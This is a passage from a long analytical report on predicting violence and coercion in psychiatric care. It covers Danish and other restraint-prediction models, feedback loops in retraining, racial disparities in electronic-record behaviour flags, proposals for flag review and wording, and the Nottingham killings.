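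The Toronto researchers therefore also see the model as a way to find bias in the system that produced its data. One of Dharma's co-authors, the anthropologist Laura Sikstrom, has led a project to build a "Fairness Dashboard" for CAMH's research database. AMS's *Co-designing a Fairness Dashboard for clinical applications of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a tool for exploring patients' social and demographic data visually. If such a tool showed unusually many false alarms among patients brought in by police, the hospital could ask why police were bringing them in and whether a health worker could go instead.

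This use of a model does not require flagging patients on the ward, so it exposes no patient to coercion. But it depends on accurate records of race, housing and citizenship, which some patients have good reason not to disclose. It is also slow, because the causes lie partly with the police and the housing system, which a hospital does not control.

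## Danish and other models that predict coercion itself

Danish hospitals must register every coercive episode, whereas staff often fail to report violence. A developer who wants complete outcome data can therefore train a model on restraint or detention instead of assaults. Such a model predicts a staff decision, which is influenced by the patient's behaviour but also by the ward's staffing, rules and habits. Most groups that have built such models hope to reduce coercion. Whether they succeed depends on how staff read the score, as a warning about what may happen to the patient or about what the patient may do.

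### Restraint in the first three days

Danielsen, Fenger and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting mechanical restraint of psychiatric inpatients by applying machine learning*, used records from the Central Denmark Region for 2011 to 2015 to try to predict which patients staff would strap to a bed within three days of admission, based on data available after the first hour. The study covered 8,869 admissions of 5,050 patients who had never been mechanically restrained. Staff restrained 100 of these patients within those three days, about 1.1% of admissions.

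A random forest, the method that the Dutch pilot also used, reached an AUC of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.93). Nine of its ten strongest predictors came from the clinical notes. At a threshold with 94% specificity, the sensitivity was 56%. At those rates, the model would flag about 582 of the 8,869 admissions, and 56 of those flags would precede restraint with belts. About nine in ten flagged patients would therefore not have been restrained.

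*CARE-ML*, by two master's students at Aarhus, Brødbæk and Kolding, later built on this work. Its model runs at six every morning and predicts whether staff will restrain the patient by hand, belt or forced medication within 48 hours. The students excluded patients whom staff had restrained in the year before admission, and every day after a first restraint. Only about 12% of admissions with restraint involved a single episode, so a model that counted repeats would mostly warn staff about patients they had already restrained.

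### Involuntary admission within six months

When a voluntary patient is discharged, the second Danish model estimates the chance that the patient will be readmitted involuntarily within 180 days. Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, trained it on about 50,000 discharges in the same region between 2013 and 2021. Its 1,828 variables include diagnoses, medication, blood tests, earlier coercion, Brøset scores and text from the notes. The best version used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It reached an AUC of 0.84 on patients held back from training.

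Perfalk and colleagues reported results at several thresholds. At the one that flagged 5% of discharges, an involuntary admission followed 36% of the flagged discharges, and the model caught 39% of all discharges that were followed by one. The median time from a first correct flag to the admission was 70 days, which leaves time to intervene. Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention* adds that about 97 of every 100 patients rated low risk avoided involuntary admission. That is only slightly more than in the whole test group, where about 95 of every 100 avoided it.

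The 36% may also overstate a little how often the model's flags are right. Together with the sensitivity, it implies that involuntary admission followed about 4.6% of discharges in the test group, compared with 3.2% in the whole dataset. At the lower rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 28 of every 100 flags would be right. Perfalk and colleagues did not test the model in another region or on a later period, and they expect it to do worse if another hospital adopts it without retraining.

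Several of the strongest predictors record what other people had done to the patient. They include an earlier detention during a voluntary stay, earlier coercion because of danger, and the word "police" in the notes. Perfalk and colleagues reasonably regard "police" as a probable sign of severe illness, but arrival with police was also associated with false alarms in Toronto.

The main model left out patients with an involuntary admission in the previous two years, because clinicians would already know about their risk. When the researchers included these patients, the cross-validated AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Past detention is thus a strong predictor of future detention. Recurring illness would produce this pattern, but so would doctors detaining patients more readily after seeing an earlier detention in their records, and the AUC does not distinguish between the two.

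### Models in Zurich, the United States, Hesse and Ontario

Hotzy, Theodoridou and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning*, used a broader label that covered seclusion, restraint and forced medication. They studied 612 involuntary patients at Zurich's university psychiatric hospital in the first half of 2016, of whom 170 underwent at least one of these measures. Using eight facts known at admission, a support vector machine identified 102 of the 170 and had an AUC of 0.74.

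To balance the two groups, the researchers dropped about half of the patients who had not experienced coercion, which makes flags look more accurate than they would be on a ward. In the reduced sample, 68% of flags were correct. With all the patients included and the same error rates, about 51% would be.

A second Zurich model used 18 variables and reached an AUC of 0.82. Some of the variables, such as length of stay, are known only at discharge, so the model can help explain coercion but cannot predict it in advance. In its data, 27% of the patients who experienced coercion had appealed for early discharge, compared with 12% of the others. A model trained to predict coercion from such data can therefore give patients a higher risk score because they used a legal right.

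*Algorithmic Prediction of Restraint and Seclusion* (2020) describes a much simpler tool for American children's wards, a "fast-and-frugal tree" made up of a short series of yes-or-no questions. It classes a child as high risk based on a diagnosis of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder or disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, an age of 12 or under, and no depressive or bipolar diagnosis. The tree had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 76%. None of the questions concerns the child's behaviour on the ward. The summary calls the outcome the "need for restraint and seclusion", although the data show only that staff used these measures.

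In the German state of Hesse, researchers trained models on admission data from eight hospitals and tested them on a ninth, repeating this so that each hospital was the test site once. One model predicted coercive treatment. When it flagged 26% of admissions, it identified 73% of the coercive treatment cases, and one flag in five was correct. Another model predicted one-to-one observation, in which a staff member stays with the patient continuously. It had a good AUC, but too few of its flags were correct for clinical use. At two of the nine hospitals, staff ordered such observation in 0.3% of cases or fewer. A patient's chance of being observed this way depends heavily on whether the hospital offers it at all.

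PRIME, the Ontario model, is harder to classify because its label covers more than violence, and Dolatabadi and colleagues leave open whether a logged restraint or seclusion counts. Their introduction does mention both, alongside suicide, as events that contribute to deterioration and injury. If they count, PRIME partly predicts staff conduct, and a recent seclusion could raise a patient's current score because recent events are an input. A hospital should settle this before it uses the model, since staff would otherwise not know whether a high score reflects the patient's behaviour or their own.

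### Ward habits in the label

A model trained to predict restraint can be accurate without measuring how dangerous patients are. Rates of mechanical restraint ranged from under 1% to 51% in Whiting and colleagues' review. Suppose two wards treat identical patients, but one mechanically restrains 1% of them and the other 50%. A model trained on the second ward would give the average patient a score 50 times as high as a model trained on the first, and each would be well calibrated on its own ward.

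Real wards treat different patients, so some of the variation in coercion is legitimate. *Our Patients Are Different*, a study of 31 German psychiatric hospitals, found only one characteristic that helped to predict how many patients experienced coercion. This was the share of patients held against their will, which explained 27% of the variation between hospitals. The other 73% includes chance and patient differences that the study did not measure, as well as habit. The 27% also partly reflects local practice, which influences who is detained.

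*Evaluation of coercive measures in different psychiatric hospitals* compared four hospitals that had the same responsibilities but organised care differently. The hospitals differed in how often they used coercion and in which kinds, and the researchers traced these differences at least partly to the institutions. Earlier research, summarised in *A cross-sectional prospective study of seclusion, restraint and involuntary medication*, points to crowding, staffing levels, staff experience and training in de-escalation.

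The Danish admission model includes variables about patients and their treatment, but none about staffing or crowding. If an understaffed ward restrains more people, a model without staffing data will link the extra restraints to whatever the ward's patients have in common, such as their diagnosis or the wording of their notes. It will then give similar patients on a well-staffed ward higher risk scores.

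Staff also restrain patients who are not violent. Daguman, Yoxall and colleagues (2026), in *Functional, Contextual, and Interventional Drivers of Formal Coercion*, cite a 15-year Finnish study in which agitation and disorientation without actual or threatened violence were the most common reasons for seclusion and restraint. In Zurich, by contrast, staff gave a threat to others as a reason in 92% of cases. A restraint label is therefore a better proxy for violence in some places than in others.

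The label also changes over time. Denmark aims to cut the number of episodes of mechanical restraint, physical holding and forced emergency sedation per 100,000 residents by 30% by 2030. According to the annual report on coercion from the Danish health authority (Sundhedsstyrelsen), *Aarsrapport for task force for forebyggelse af tvang i psykiatrien for 2025*, the combined number has fallen since the baseline. A model trained on restraints from 2011 to 2015 would reflect older practice.

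The type of force may also have changed. Hoeyer, Munk and Wadmann (2025) describe an official account in which Danish staff, whose use of mechanical restraint was closely monitored, replaced it with other kinds of force. They argue that this account uses the data very selectively and undervalues the staff's efforts. If the official account is right, a model that counts only mechanical restraint would rate a patient as low risk when staff are likely to sedate them by force instead. A label that covers all types of force, like the one in *CARE-ML*, avoids this problem.

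Daguman and colleagues modelled the ward's influence on coercion. Over 324 days, nurses on three Australian units recorded 2,955 attempts to calm a situation, including what had set off the behaviour and how they responded. The models left out diagnosis and sex, and predicted a unit's coercion for a whole day instead of a patient's risk. The strongest predictors included incidents directed at nurses, self-harm, reactions to difficult physical surroundings, and the use of certain calming techniques. Those techniques may predict coercion only because nurses use them in the hardest situations. Such a model does not flag individual patients, and a ward can change several of its predictors.

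### When the response changes the record

A score can also change the events that a hospital later uses to judge it. Suppose a ward has 100 flagged patients, 10 of whom would become violent without intervention. If staff offer help early and prevent half of the violence, 5 incidents remain, and only 5% of the flags look right because the flags helped prevent the rest. If staff instead respond to the flags by restraining 30 of the 100, and the hospital counts restraint as the event, 30% of the flags look right because the flags led to the restraint.

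| Among 100 flagged patients | No response | Early help | Restraint of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have become violent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Event used to check the score | Violence | Violence | Restraint |
| Events in the record | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Flags that look right | 10% | 5% | 30% |

Even if all 10 potentially violent patients were among the 30, staff restrained at least 20 people needlessly, and each needless restraint appears in the record as a correct prediction. A manager who compared only the bottom row would prefer the ward that restrained people.

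Developers regularly retrain models on recent data, and Perfalk and colleagues recommend recalibrating theirs. These updates make the distortion permanent. If early help cuts violence among some patients from 10% to 5%, a model retrained to predict violence would give similar patients a risk of 5%. With a threshold of 8%, they would lose their flags and the help that came with them. Violence would return to 10%, the next retraining would restore the flags, and the ward would alternate between giving and withdrawing help.

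Retraining on restraint can push the score upward instead. Suppose staff would restrain 10% of these patients without any score, and that they add two thirds of whatever score they see:

**share restrained = 10% + ⅔ × score**

The first model, trained before anyone saw a score, predicts a 10% risk. Staff who see that score restrain about 17% of patients. A model retrained on those records predicts 17%, and staff then restrain 21%. Both figures rise with each retraining until they meet at 30%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but staff restrain three times as many patients as before, although the patients have not changed. This example assumes that staff restrain 10% of patients plus two thirds of the score. The two thirds is an invented figure, but any positive influence of the score on staff would push the rate up in the same way.

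*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still distinguish well between high-risk and low-risk patients after a hospital introduces it, because the harm makes the predictions come true. It also shows that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because it has not changed the outcomes. If a flag from one of the Danish models leads to help that prevents a restraint, the model will therefore seem to have overestimated the risk.

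Recording what staff did after each flag would be useful, but sicker patients usually receive more help, so comparing patients who received more help with those who received less would still be uneven. A more reliable check is to hide the scores of a small, randomly chosen group of patients from staff and use their outcomes for retraining. This may deprive some flagged patients of useful help, so it is defensible only while nobody knows whether the help works.

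### The case for predicting coercion

The Danish researchers want to predict coercion to prevent it. In Aarhus University's *Big data can spot psychiatric inpatients*, Andreas Danielsen calls mechanical restraint a drastic intervention that psychiatry has long tried to avoid. He hopes an automatic warning will help staff find the patients who could benefit from more intensive treatment. Brødbæk and Kolding likewise want staff to shift time to patients at risk to avoid using force.

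For patients going home, Perfalk and colleagues propose closer outpatient treatment or a crisis plan, in which a patient states in advance what should happen in a relapse. They use the score as a reason to offer help that a patient can refuse, and never to justify force. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the group's senior researcher, says the algorithm "cannot replace clinical assessment".

If staff read the score as a prediction of coercion, it matters less that the training label reflects ward habits. When a ward often straps down young men with psychosis, a newly admitted young man with psychosis is at risk of being strapped down, whatever the reason, so a high score for him is correct. It would be a mistake to read that score as a measure of how dangerous he is or how much he needs restraint.

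False positives also do little harm if the response is mild. Perfalk and colleagues tested their model's usefulness at thresholds between 2% and 20%, which means treating a missed involuntary admission as 49 times (at 2%) to 4 times (at 20%) as bad as an unnecessary intervention. They think nobody would tolerate a higher threshold for such mild measures. Across this range, the model was more useful than intervening with everyone or nobody.

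The same figures do not support a coercive response. The 36% share of correct flags cannot be compared with the 25% threshold for seclusion in the earlier example, because that threshold refers to the chance of violence. The 36% is the chance that doctors will detain a flagged patient, perhaps for reasons unrelated to violence.

The weak point is how staff respond when a model flags a patient. "More intensive treatment" could mean more time with a nurse, but on a busy ward it could also mean more sedation. Staff who see a warning about restraint at the morning handover may become wary of the patient, as one interviewee in Malmö feared. The researchers' stated intentions cannot prevent either outcome.

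Even voluntary follow-up could increase coercion. A nurse who visits a patient every week is more likely to notice a relapse and may arrange an involuntary admission that would otherwise not have happened. The admission might be the right decision, but it would count as both a correct prediction and a failure to prevent coercion. Patients might have views on whether they want such close attention, but Perfalk and colleagues involved neither patients nor the public in their study.

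### The trial that would settle it

A trial of the Danish models could use the design that would suit the Dutch model, showing staff the scores on randomly chosen wards and hiding them on the rest. All wards would need the same training and the same list of voluntary responses, such as time with a nurse, a change of surroundings or a crisis plan, so that they differ only in whether staff see the scores.

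The main outcome should include every kind of coercion, measured in episodes and hours, so that a switch from belts to injections does not look like progress. The researchers should count assaults and injuries, in case staff avoid force at the expense of safety. They should also measure coercion among unflagged patients, who might get less attention if staff focus on the flagged ones. For the model that makes predictions at discharge, outpatient clinics would take the place of wards.

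Such a trial would have to be large. In the 2019 data, about 9.6% of flagged patients were later mechanically restrained. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate at the 5% significance level, the trial would need about 900 flagged patients, and therefore nearly 14,000 admissions, over one and a half times the number in the original five-year dataset. Assigning whole wards would raise the number further, because patients on the same ward resemble each other. Counting holding and forced medication as well would lower it by providing more events.

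No one appears to have run this trial. In 2024, Perfalk and colleagues wrote that their hospitals were putting the restraint model into use, and they left the usefulness of the admission model to later research. Their group had already run a randomised experiment, but it measured whether information about such tools increased staff's trust in them, and more trust is useful only if the tools help.

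Zhang, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Monitoring and Predictive Analytics for Preventing and Reducing Restrictive Practices*, state that prediction alone does not reduce coercion, and that it remains unclear what care follows an alert. They are reviewing the research and expect to finish in July 2027. The Central Denmark Region could run its own comparison before the review is finished. Hospital groups rarely introduce software everywhere at once, so the region could switch on the warnings in a random order and use its existing coercion register to compare wards that have them with wards still waiting.

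## Violence flags in hospital records and the stigma they carry

A patient's past can also influence later decisions even when no risk model is used. Staff who have felt threatened can attach a behavioural flag to the patient's electronic record, a warning that appears when a colleague opens the record. Most research on these flags comes from American emergency departments, where staff decide whether to restrain an agitated patient and often whether to start an involuntary admission.

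### Setting and removing a flag

*Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags* (Seeburger, Gonzales and colleagues, 2023) describes a Philadelphia emergency department where any nurse, doctor or technician can flag a patient's record. They can do so for verbal, physical or sexual assault, or for another safety problem, such as trying to break into a medication cart. They enter the date and describe the incident in free text. Staff who later open the record see an icon and a pop-up that they must acknowledge. The department has no rules on how to treat a flagged patient and no standard process for removing a flag.

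Other hospitals leave the decision to a central team. At the San Francisco children's hospitals studied in *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Edwell, Huang and colleagues, 2025), staff reported concerns to a safety team, which decided whether to set a flag. The team had no guidelines on what justified a flag or when to remove one.

Without such rules, staff use flags for many purposes. For *Lower the Flag*, Kopp, Kryzhanovskaya and Garcia (2024) read the flags of 518 patients at a general medicine practice. In some, staff warned of a risk, arranged practical matters or defended the patient. In others, they described the patient's behaviour as criminal, implied that the patient overused care, or vented irritation without proposing a plan.

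Schill, Luginbuhl and Leiberg report in *Flagged and at risk* that staff at a Wisconsin hospital had to flag any patient who showed "Level 3" behaviour. This category ranged from a light push to choking someone, and included arriving in restraints with the police. Staff could ask the risk managers to review a flag they thought was out of date, but nobody was responsible for reviewing flags routinely, and Schill and colleagues call the removal process nonfunctional.

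In 2024 a project team examined the violence flags of 100 adult inpatients. It recommended removing 15 flags, downgrading 5 and editing 69 that lacked a date, a factual description or a note of what staff had tried. The other 11 needed no change. Patients aged 71 to 90 had 37 of the flags, and 59% of these patients had dementia or a similar disorder. The team developed its criteria on the same 100 records, so reviewers at another hospital might get different proportions. Many of the 69 incomplete flags may have recorded real incidents, but neither the patient nor a new nurse could have checked them.

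### Who gets flagged

Four American studies, including the one by Edwell and colleagues, compared Black and White patients after adjusting for characteristics such as age and sex. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) and *Disparities Associated With Electronic Behavioral Alerts for Safety and Violence Concerns* (Haimovich, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) covered adults in emergency departments. *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* (Foltz, Badolato and colleagues, 2025) covered young people who came to an emergency department with mental health problems.

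| Study | Setting | Flagged | Black compared with White patients (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 3 emergency departments, 2017–2019 | 683 of 195,601 patients | 2.52 times the rate (2.31–2.76) |
| Haimovich and colleagues | 10 emergency departments, 2013–2022 | 653 patients in 2.9 million visits | 2.60 times the odds (2.13–3.17) |
| Foltz and colleagues | 1 children's emergency department, 2020–2022 | 627 of 4,119 assessed visits | 1.71 times the odds (1.24–2.35) |
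| Edwell and colleagues | Children's inpatient care, 2012–2021 | 236 of 55,865 stays | 2.07 times the rate (1.32–3.25) |

The first ratio probably overstates the gap between patients, because it appears to count every flagged visit. Flagged Black patients averaged nearly 12 visits each, and flagged White patients about 6. There were about 4 flags per 1,000 Black patients, compared with 2.4 per 1,000 White patients.

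None of these studies counted the incidents that went unflagged, so, as in Toronto, part of the gap may come from uneven reporting. Foltz and colleagues come closest to testing this. In their department, a social worker completes a form on violence, threats and impulsive behaviour, then chooses a risk level, which the form does not calculate. In the 299 cases where the form recorded a history of violence but no other aggressive behaviour, social workers gave a high-risk flag to 72 of the 222 Black patients (32%) and 3 of the 28 White patients (11%).

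The ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only three flagged White patients, and the social workers may have known things that the form did not capture. It is still the best evidence that patients with the same recorded history are labelled differently. A high-risk alert also appears at every later emergency visit, even if a social worker has since rated the patient as low risk.

Some flags concern people other than the patient, so a child can acquire a record of trouble because of something an adult did. In Edwell and colleagues' study, 88 of the 236 flags were on babies under one year old, so staff were presumably reacting to the parents. About a third of all the flags were child-protection holds, which are not warnings of violence. *Policing of Black Children and Their Families by Health Care Professionals* (Peek, Wesevich and Shim, 2025) describes flagging as a form of policing.

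Psychiatric patients are also over-represented among flagged patients. In Kopp and colleagues' study, 62.5% of flagged patients had a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 30.7% of all patients in the practice.

### How staff treat flagged patients

Flagged patients more often leave before their care is complete. Haimovich and colleagues found that patients left early in 7.8% of visits with a safety flag, compared with 1.5% of visits without one. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, patients left early or without seeing a clinician in about 15% of flagged visits, and flagged patients had fewer laboratory tests, scans and medications than other patients.

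Stigma does not explain all of this difference. Triage nurses put 9.8% of flagged visits in the least urgent category, compared with 3.0% of other visits, and minor complaints need fewer tests. Flagged patients may also leave because they are intoxicated or distressed, which may be why they were flagged. But a nurse who has seen the flag may take the patient's complaint less seriously, so the flag itself could lower the urgency rating.

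Among flagged patients, Black patients spent a median of 28 minutes in the waiting room, compared with 18 minutes for White patients. Black patients had no imaging in 63% of visits, compared with 56% for White patients. Agarwal and colleagues consider these differences small and conclude that hospitals should first correct how staff set flags.

The evidence on restraint is harder to interpret. Foltz and colleagues cite *Factors associated with physical restraint* (2024), a study from an urban emergency department, as showing that patients flagged for violent behaviour had higher odds of being restrained. Relias Media's *Risk Factors for Physical Restraint in ED* describes a similar association with a history of violence at Massachusetts General Hospital. Both results could be explained by flagged patients being more violent, and neither study compared them with similar patients whose flags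 staff could not see.

Racial differences in restraint also do not always follow those in flags, so a gap in flags does not necessarily produce an equal gap in coercion. *Factors associated with physical restraint* found that Black patients had 42% lower odds of restraint than White patients, while American Indian patients had 42% higher odds. *Comparing Disparate Application of Physical Restraints*, a study of mental health patients at two San Francisco emergency departments, found that Black patients had 54% higher odds than Asian patients.

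Some hospitals attach restrictions to the flag. At American veterans' hospitals, a flag can require a police escort on the premises or a metal-detector search before the patient receives care. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems*, a review of alert systems in policing, cites Weinberger and colleagues' concern that such measures risk criminalising emotional distress.

### Harm without coercion

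A flag can harm a patient even if nobody restrains them. One way is by leading staff to interpret ambiguous behaviour as a threat or a psychiatric symptom. The evidence for this is mostly staff accounts of their own and their colleagues' behaviour. One Philadelphia nurse thought people treated flagged patients differently even when the flag was for "just being loud". Another said that with the pop-ups, "usually you don't read any of it" and you just conclude that the person is aggressive.

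A composite case from a psychiatrist's clinical experience shows how this could lead to a medical error. Paramedics bring in a confused man they found wandering in the street. The emergency doctor clicks through alerts for suicide and violence risk and sees a history of psychosis and stimulant use. With an injured patient arriving within minutes, he places the man on a psychiatric hold. The next day a nurse finds an infected wound, and doctors conclude that sepsis probably caused the confusion.

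The case illustrates a mechanism but cannot show how often it operates. The underlying mistake is common, though. Studies have estimated that 46% to 64% of patients with delirium (sudden confusion caused by physical illness) have a wrong diagnosis when doctors refer them to psychiatry, and the risk of misdiagnosis is often higher for those with a psychiatric history. Nobody has shown how much a flag adds to that risk.

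Staff may also believe a flagged patient less, though this claim rests mostly on argument. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study that found more signs of clinicians' disbelief in the records of Black patients than in those of White patients, but the study did not examine flags. Another composite case by the same psychiatrist concerns a woman in a seclusion room who notices a camera while changing her clothes and shouts that staff are watching her. At her commitment hearing, a psychiatrist cites her "acute paranoia about video cameras". The camera was real and her complaint was reasonable, but the psychiatrist at the hearing treated it as a symptom because she was a psychotic patient.

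A violence flag may make patients lose trust and avoid care. The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast, discusses interviews that Gonzales and colleagues held with 25 emergency department patients. Some feared that a flag based on one bad day would misrepresent them, lead to worse care and discourage them from coming back. They also worried about racial bias. Others thought a flag could help staff prepare or prompt a patient to behave better.

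None of the 25 patients interviewed had a flag, so the interviews show how patients expect flags to affect them. The high rate of early departures is consistent with their fears, but it has other possible causes. *Don't Label Me* reports interviews with people who had been through a behavioural emergency, but it is about their sedation, and flags may affect patients differently.

Patients may also come to share the judgement and see themselves as dangerous, though this step has the least support. Many never learn that they have a flag, so the judgement can reach them only through the way staff behave. Currents' *Behavioral Safety & Patient Alerts in the EMR*, written for neurocritical care staff, describes how staff often called security to one patient's bedside. Nobody could identify direct harm, but the patient and his family had a poor experience. Stigma research could examine whether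 such experiences change how patients see themselves, but it seldom deals with risk assessment. Crocker and Leclair, in *From risky individuals to risky systems*, mapped the keywords of the most cited papers in forensic mental health and found that stigma and risk assessment formed largely separate clusters.

There is better evidence that the label affects how other services treat people. Risk managers at the Wisconsin hospital had seen other hospitals refuse flagged patients, providers end their care, and home care become difficult to arrange. These are reports of actual events, though without counts. *The role of digital and algorithm-based alert systems* reports that people with a mental health flag in police systems were more likely to face charges and spent longer in custody than people without one. Differences in the alleged offences could explain some of that.

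### A past act and a forecast

A violence flag refers to an event, so the patient can deny that it happened, name a witness or explain what led up to it. A risk score is much harder to dispute. If a model gives a patient a 12% risk of violence and he stays calm all day, this does not prove the score wrong, because 88 of every 100 patients with that score should stay calm. To challenge the score, he would need to show that an input was false or that the model was poorly calibrated for people like him, and he rarely has access to the inputs or the calibration data.

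A flag is easier to contest in principle, but the patient has to know that it exists, and the entry has to contain a date and a description. Most of the Wisconsin flags lacked a date, a description or both.

An accurate flag can also mislead. If a patient hit a nurse while delirious, the flag is a poor guide to how he will act once the delirium has passed. Staff use the flag as a forecast, but it has no stated probability and often no end date. A Brøset score expires after 24 hours, whereas a Philadelphia nurse interviewed in 2022 was still seeing a flag from 2015 on a patient who had never given her any trouble.

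The accuracy of that forecast is largely unknown. Haimovich and colleagues counted 1,364 separate alerts on 789 patients, so 575 came after a patient's first. Across 6,775 flagged visits, that is about one further alert for every 12 visits, or 8%. This is a very rough guide to how often flagged patients cause another incident, because staff leave many incidents unreported and may write several alerts about one event. If it is roughly right, the risk is high enough to justify preparation and a careful conversation, but far below the 25% threshold for seclusion in the earlier example.

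Flags and scores can also reinforce each other. If a hospital removes a mistaken flag but leaves the incident in the log, that entry can still raise the patient's score in a model such as PRIME.

### The case for warning staff

More than half of the 25 nurses whom Seeburger and colleagues interviewed believed that a flag had prevented a dangerous encounter. One described a patient with thoughts of killing people, whose flag mentioned that he had carried a concealed weapon. He told her that he would have cut whoever was closest if staff had not taken his knife. A flag can also prompt staff to place a patient where more colleagues are nearby. About a fifth of the nurses said that flags made them more compassionate, and one tries to be "almost nicer" to flagged patients.

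Without flags, staff would still warn each other. In the SGEM's opening scenario, a doctor tells a colleague that an agitated patient is "a real piece of work". A remark like that reaches only some of the staff, and the patient cannot ask anyone to correct it. Staff in Malmö told Lindkvist and colleagues that rating every patient on the same list was fairer than "shooting from the hip" because someone looked scary, and that predictable assessments made it easier to explain rules to patients.

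These are good reasons for a written warning, but the evidence that flags reduce violence is weak. Schill and colleagues cite a 92% fall in violent incidents in the year after one organisation introduced flags. Staff set flags after incidents, so some improvement would probably have followed anyway, as on the Swiss wards. Edwell and colleagues include flags among the measures that a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the research, found did not reliably reduce violence, but according to the SGEM, the review did not cover flags.

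Most of the Philadelphia nurses also called flags unhelpful, because a flag does not stop a patient from becoming violent. American law requires emergency departments to treat people in an emergency, even if they have flags. Some nurses skip the form at the end of a 12-hour shift, so a missing flag is poor evidence that a patient is safe.

### Expiry, review, notice and correction

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a flag should lapse after a fixed period, such as a year from the incident. This would work even in a hospital where nobody has time to check flags, and it would have removed the 2015 flag long before the nurse saw it. However, staff would have no warning about a patient who attacked someone and returned more than a year later. A hospital could reduce that risk by letting staff renew a flag if they record a reason.

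Review is more precise but takes staff time. The Wisconsin hospital now plans to check every flag twice a year, after a project that took more than 180 staff hours. The continuing workload should be modest because flags are rare. If each check took ten minutes, reviewing the 683 flagged patients in Agarwal and colleagues' study twice a year would take about 230 hours a year across three emergency departments.

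The Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham has a fuller set of rules. Its *Application and Review of Patient Safety Risk Flags* allows a flag only after a physical assault or a credible threat of imminent harm. Disruptive behaviour, drug use, self-harm and an impression that someone might become violent do not qualify. A committee meets within two working days of an incident, though staff can set a temporary flag immediately if the danger is extreme. The committee reviews each flag at least every six months and can remove it if the patient's delirium has resolved or the patient has made several visits without trouble.

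These criteria would exclude many existing flags. Arriving in police restraints would not be enough by itself, as it was in Wisconsin. Verbal incidents, the subject of 36% of the alerts in Haimovich and colleagues' study, would count only if they included a credible threat. But a committee does not guarantee fairness, since a central team decided on flags at the San Francisco children's hospitals and Black children still received them at twice the rate of White children. That team had no written criteria, so MGB's rules may work better, but the policy includes no results.

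MGB's rules also let staff request the removal of a flag, but they do not mention telling the patient or allowing an appeal. Most proposals for correcting flags depend on patients being told about them. Gonzales and colleagues' interviewees felt strongly that staff should tell patients about a flag, although some feared that doing so during the visit could start a new conflict. The Philadelphia nurses were divided. One thought patients should know that security staff were aware of their behaviour, and another expected the news to damage trust, especially when the reason for the flag was trivial.

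A hospital could reduce the risk of a confrontation by telling the patient about the flag after the visit, in a letter that describes the incident and gives the review date and how to object. Immediate notice would be safer for some patients than for others, and a person with dementia would need a relative to receive the letter. Not telling patients is also risky now that many can read their records online. Staff in Malmö worried about how patients would react if they found out afterwards that someone had screened them for violence.

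American patients already have the right to request changes to their medical records, and hospitals must generally respond within 60 days. Few seem to use it for this purpose. In one study, 181 patients made 818 requests over seven years, and 70 concerned behaviour in the clinic. A hospital can also refuse to change an accurate entry. The delirious patient would therefore need a right to add context or ask for the flag's removal, and to have someone other than the person who set it decide.

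The most promising remedy is to change what the flag contains. MGB requires the care team to write a safety plan with each flag that explains how colleagues can reduce the risk. Montminy, quoted by Kusterbeck, recommends sharing the cues that precede a patient's violence and the strategies that calm the patient. At the University of California, San Francisco, Kopp (2024) proposed that a central group write the flags to keep out stigmatising language.

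Instead of "Aggressive, use caution", a better flag might read, "On 3 March, after four hours without pain relief, he pushed a nurse's arm away. He calmed down when she explained the delay. Tell him before touching him." This version is easier to dispute because it gives a date and a sequence of events. It also includes an instruction for the next nurse, as the Melbourne protocol did.

No trial has tested this kind of wording in flags, and any benefit would depend on staff reading it. One Philadelphia nurse complained that the pop-up's small print did not immediately show the reason for the flag. Hospitals would need to put the trigger and the helpful response in the first line, so nurses see them before closing the window.

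## The Nottingham killings and the cost of missed risk

A violence flag can follow a patient for years after a single incident. In Nottingham, England, staff lost track of much more serious warnings about Valdo Calocane, a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. On 13 June 2023 he stabbed three people to death: the students Barnaby Webber and Grace O'Malley-Kumar, both 19, and Ian Coates, a 65-year-old school caretaker. He then drove Coates's van into three pedestrians, who survived with serious injuries. The local mental health service had discharged him nine months earlier.

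The killings matter to the debate over risk scores because they are the kind of false negative the public fears most, and each such case adds to the demand for better prediction. Nobody alleges that an algorithm failed. The Nottingham Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Deborah Taylor, heard evidence from February to June 2026 and closing submissions in September. It has not yet published its findings, so the record consists of earlier reviews and the witnesses' evidence.

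### What staff knew and decided

The warnings began in 2020. VP News' *Inquiry told killer not sectioned over race fears* reports that police arrested Calocane for the second time within weeks after he repeatedly kicked a neighbour's door. The occupant jumped from a first-floor window and suffered serious spinal injuries. A hospital then detained him for about three weeks, the first of four admissions under the Mental Health Act. He later attacked police officers.

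He stopped taking his medication soon after leaving hospital several times. A long-acting injection would have covered him for weeks and shown staff when he missed a dose. He never had one, partly because he disliked needles, according to the independent review that NHS England published in February 2025. VP News also reports evidence that fears about race had kept staff from detaining him. The Toronto audit is a reason to worry about detaining too many Black patients, but a pattern across thousands of patients cannot show whether a particular patient needs to be in hospital.

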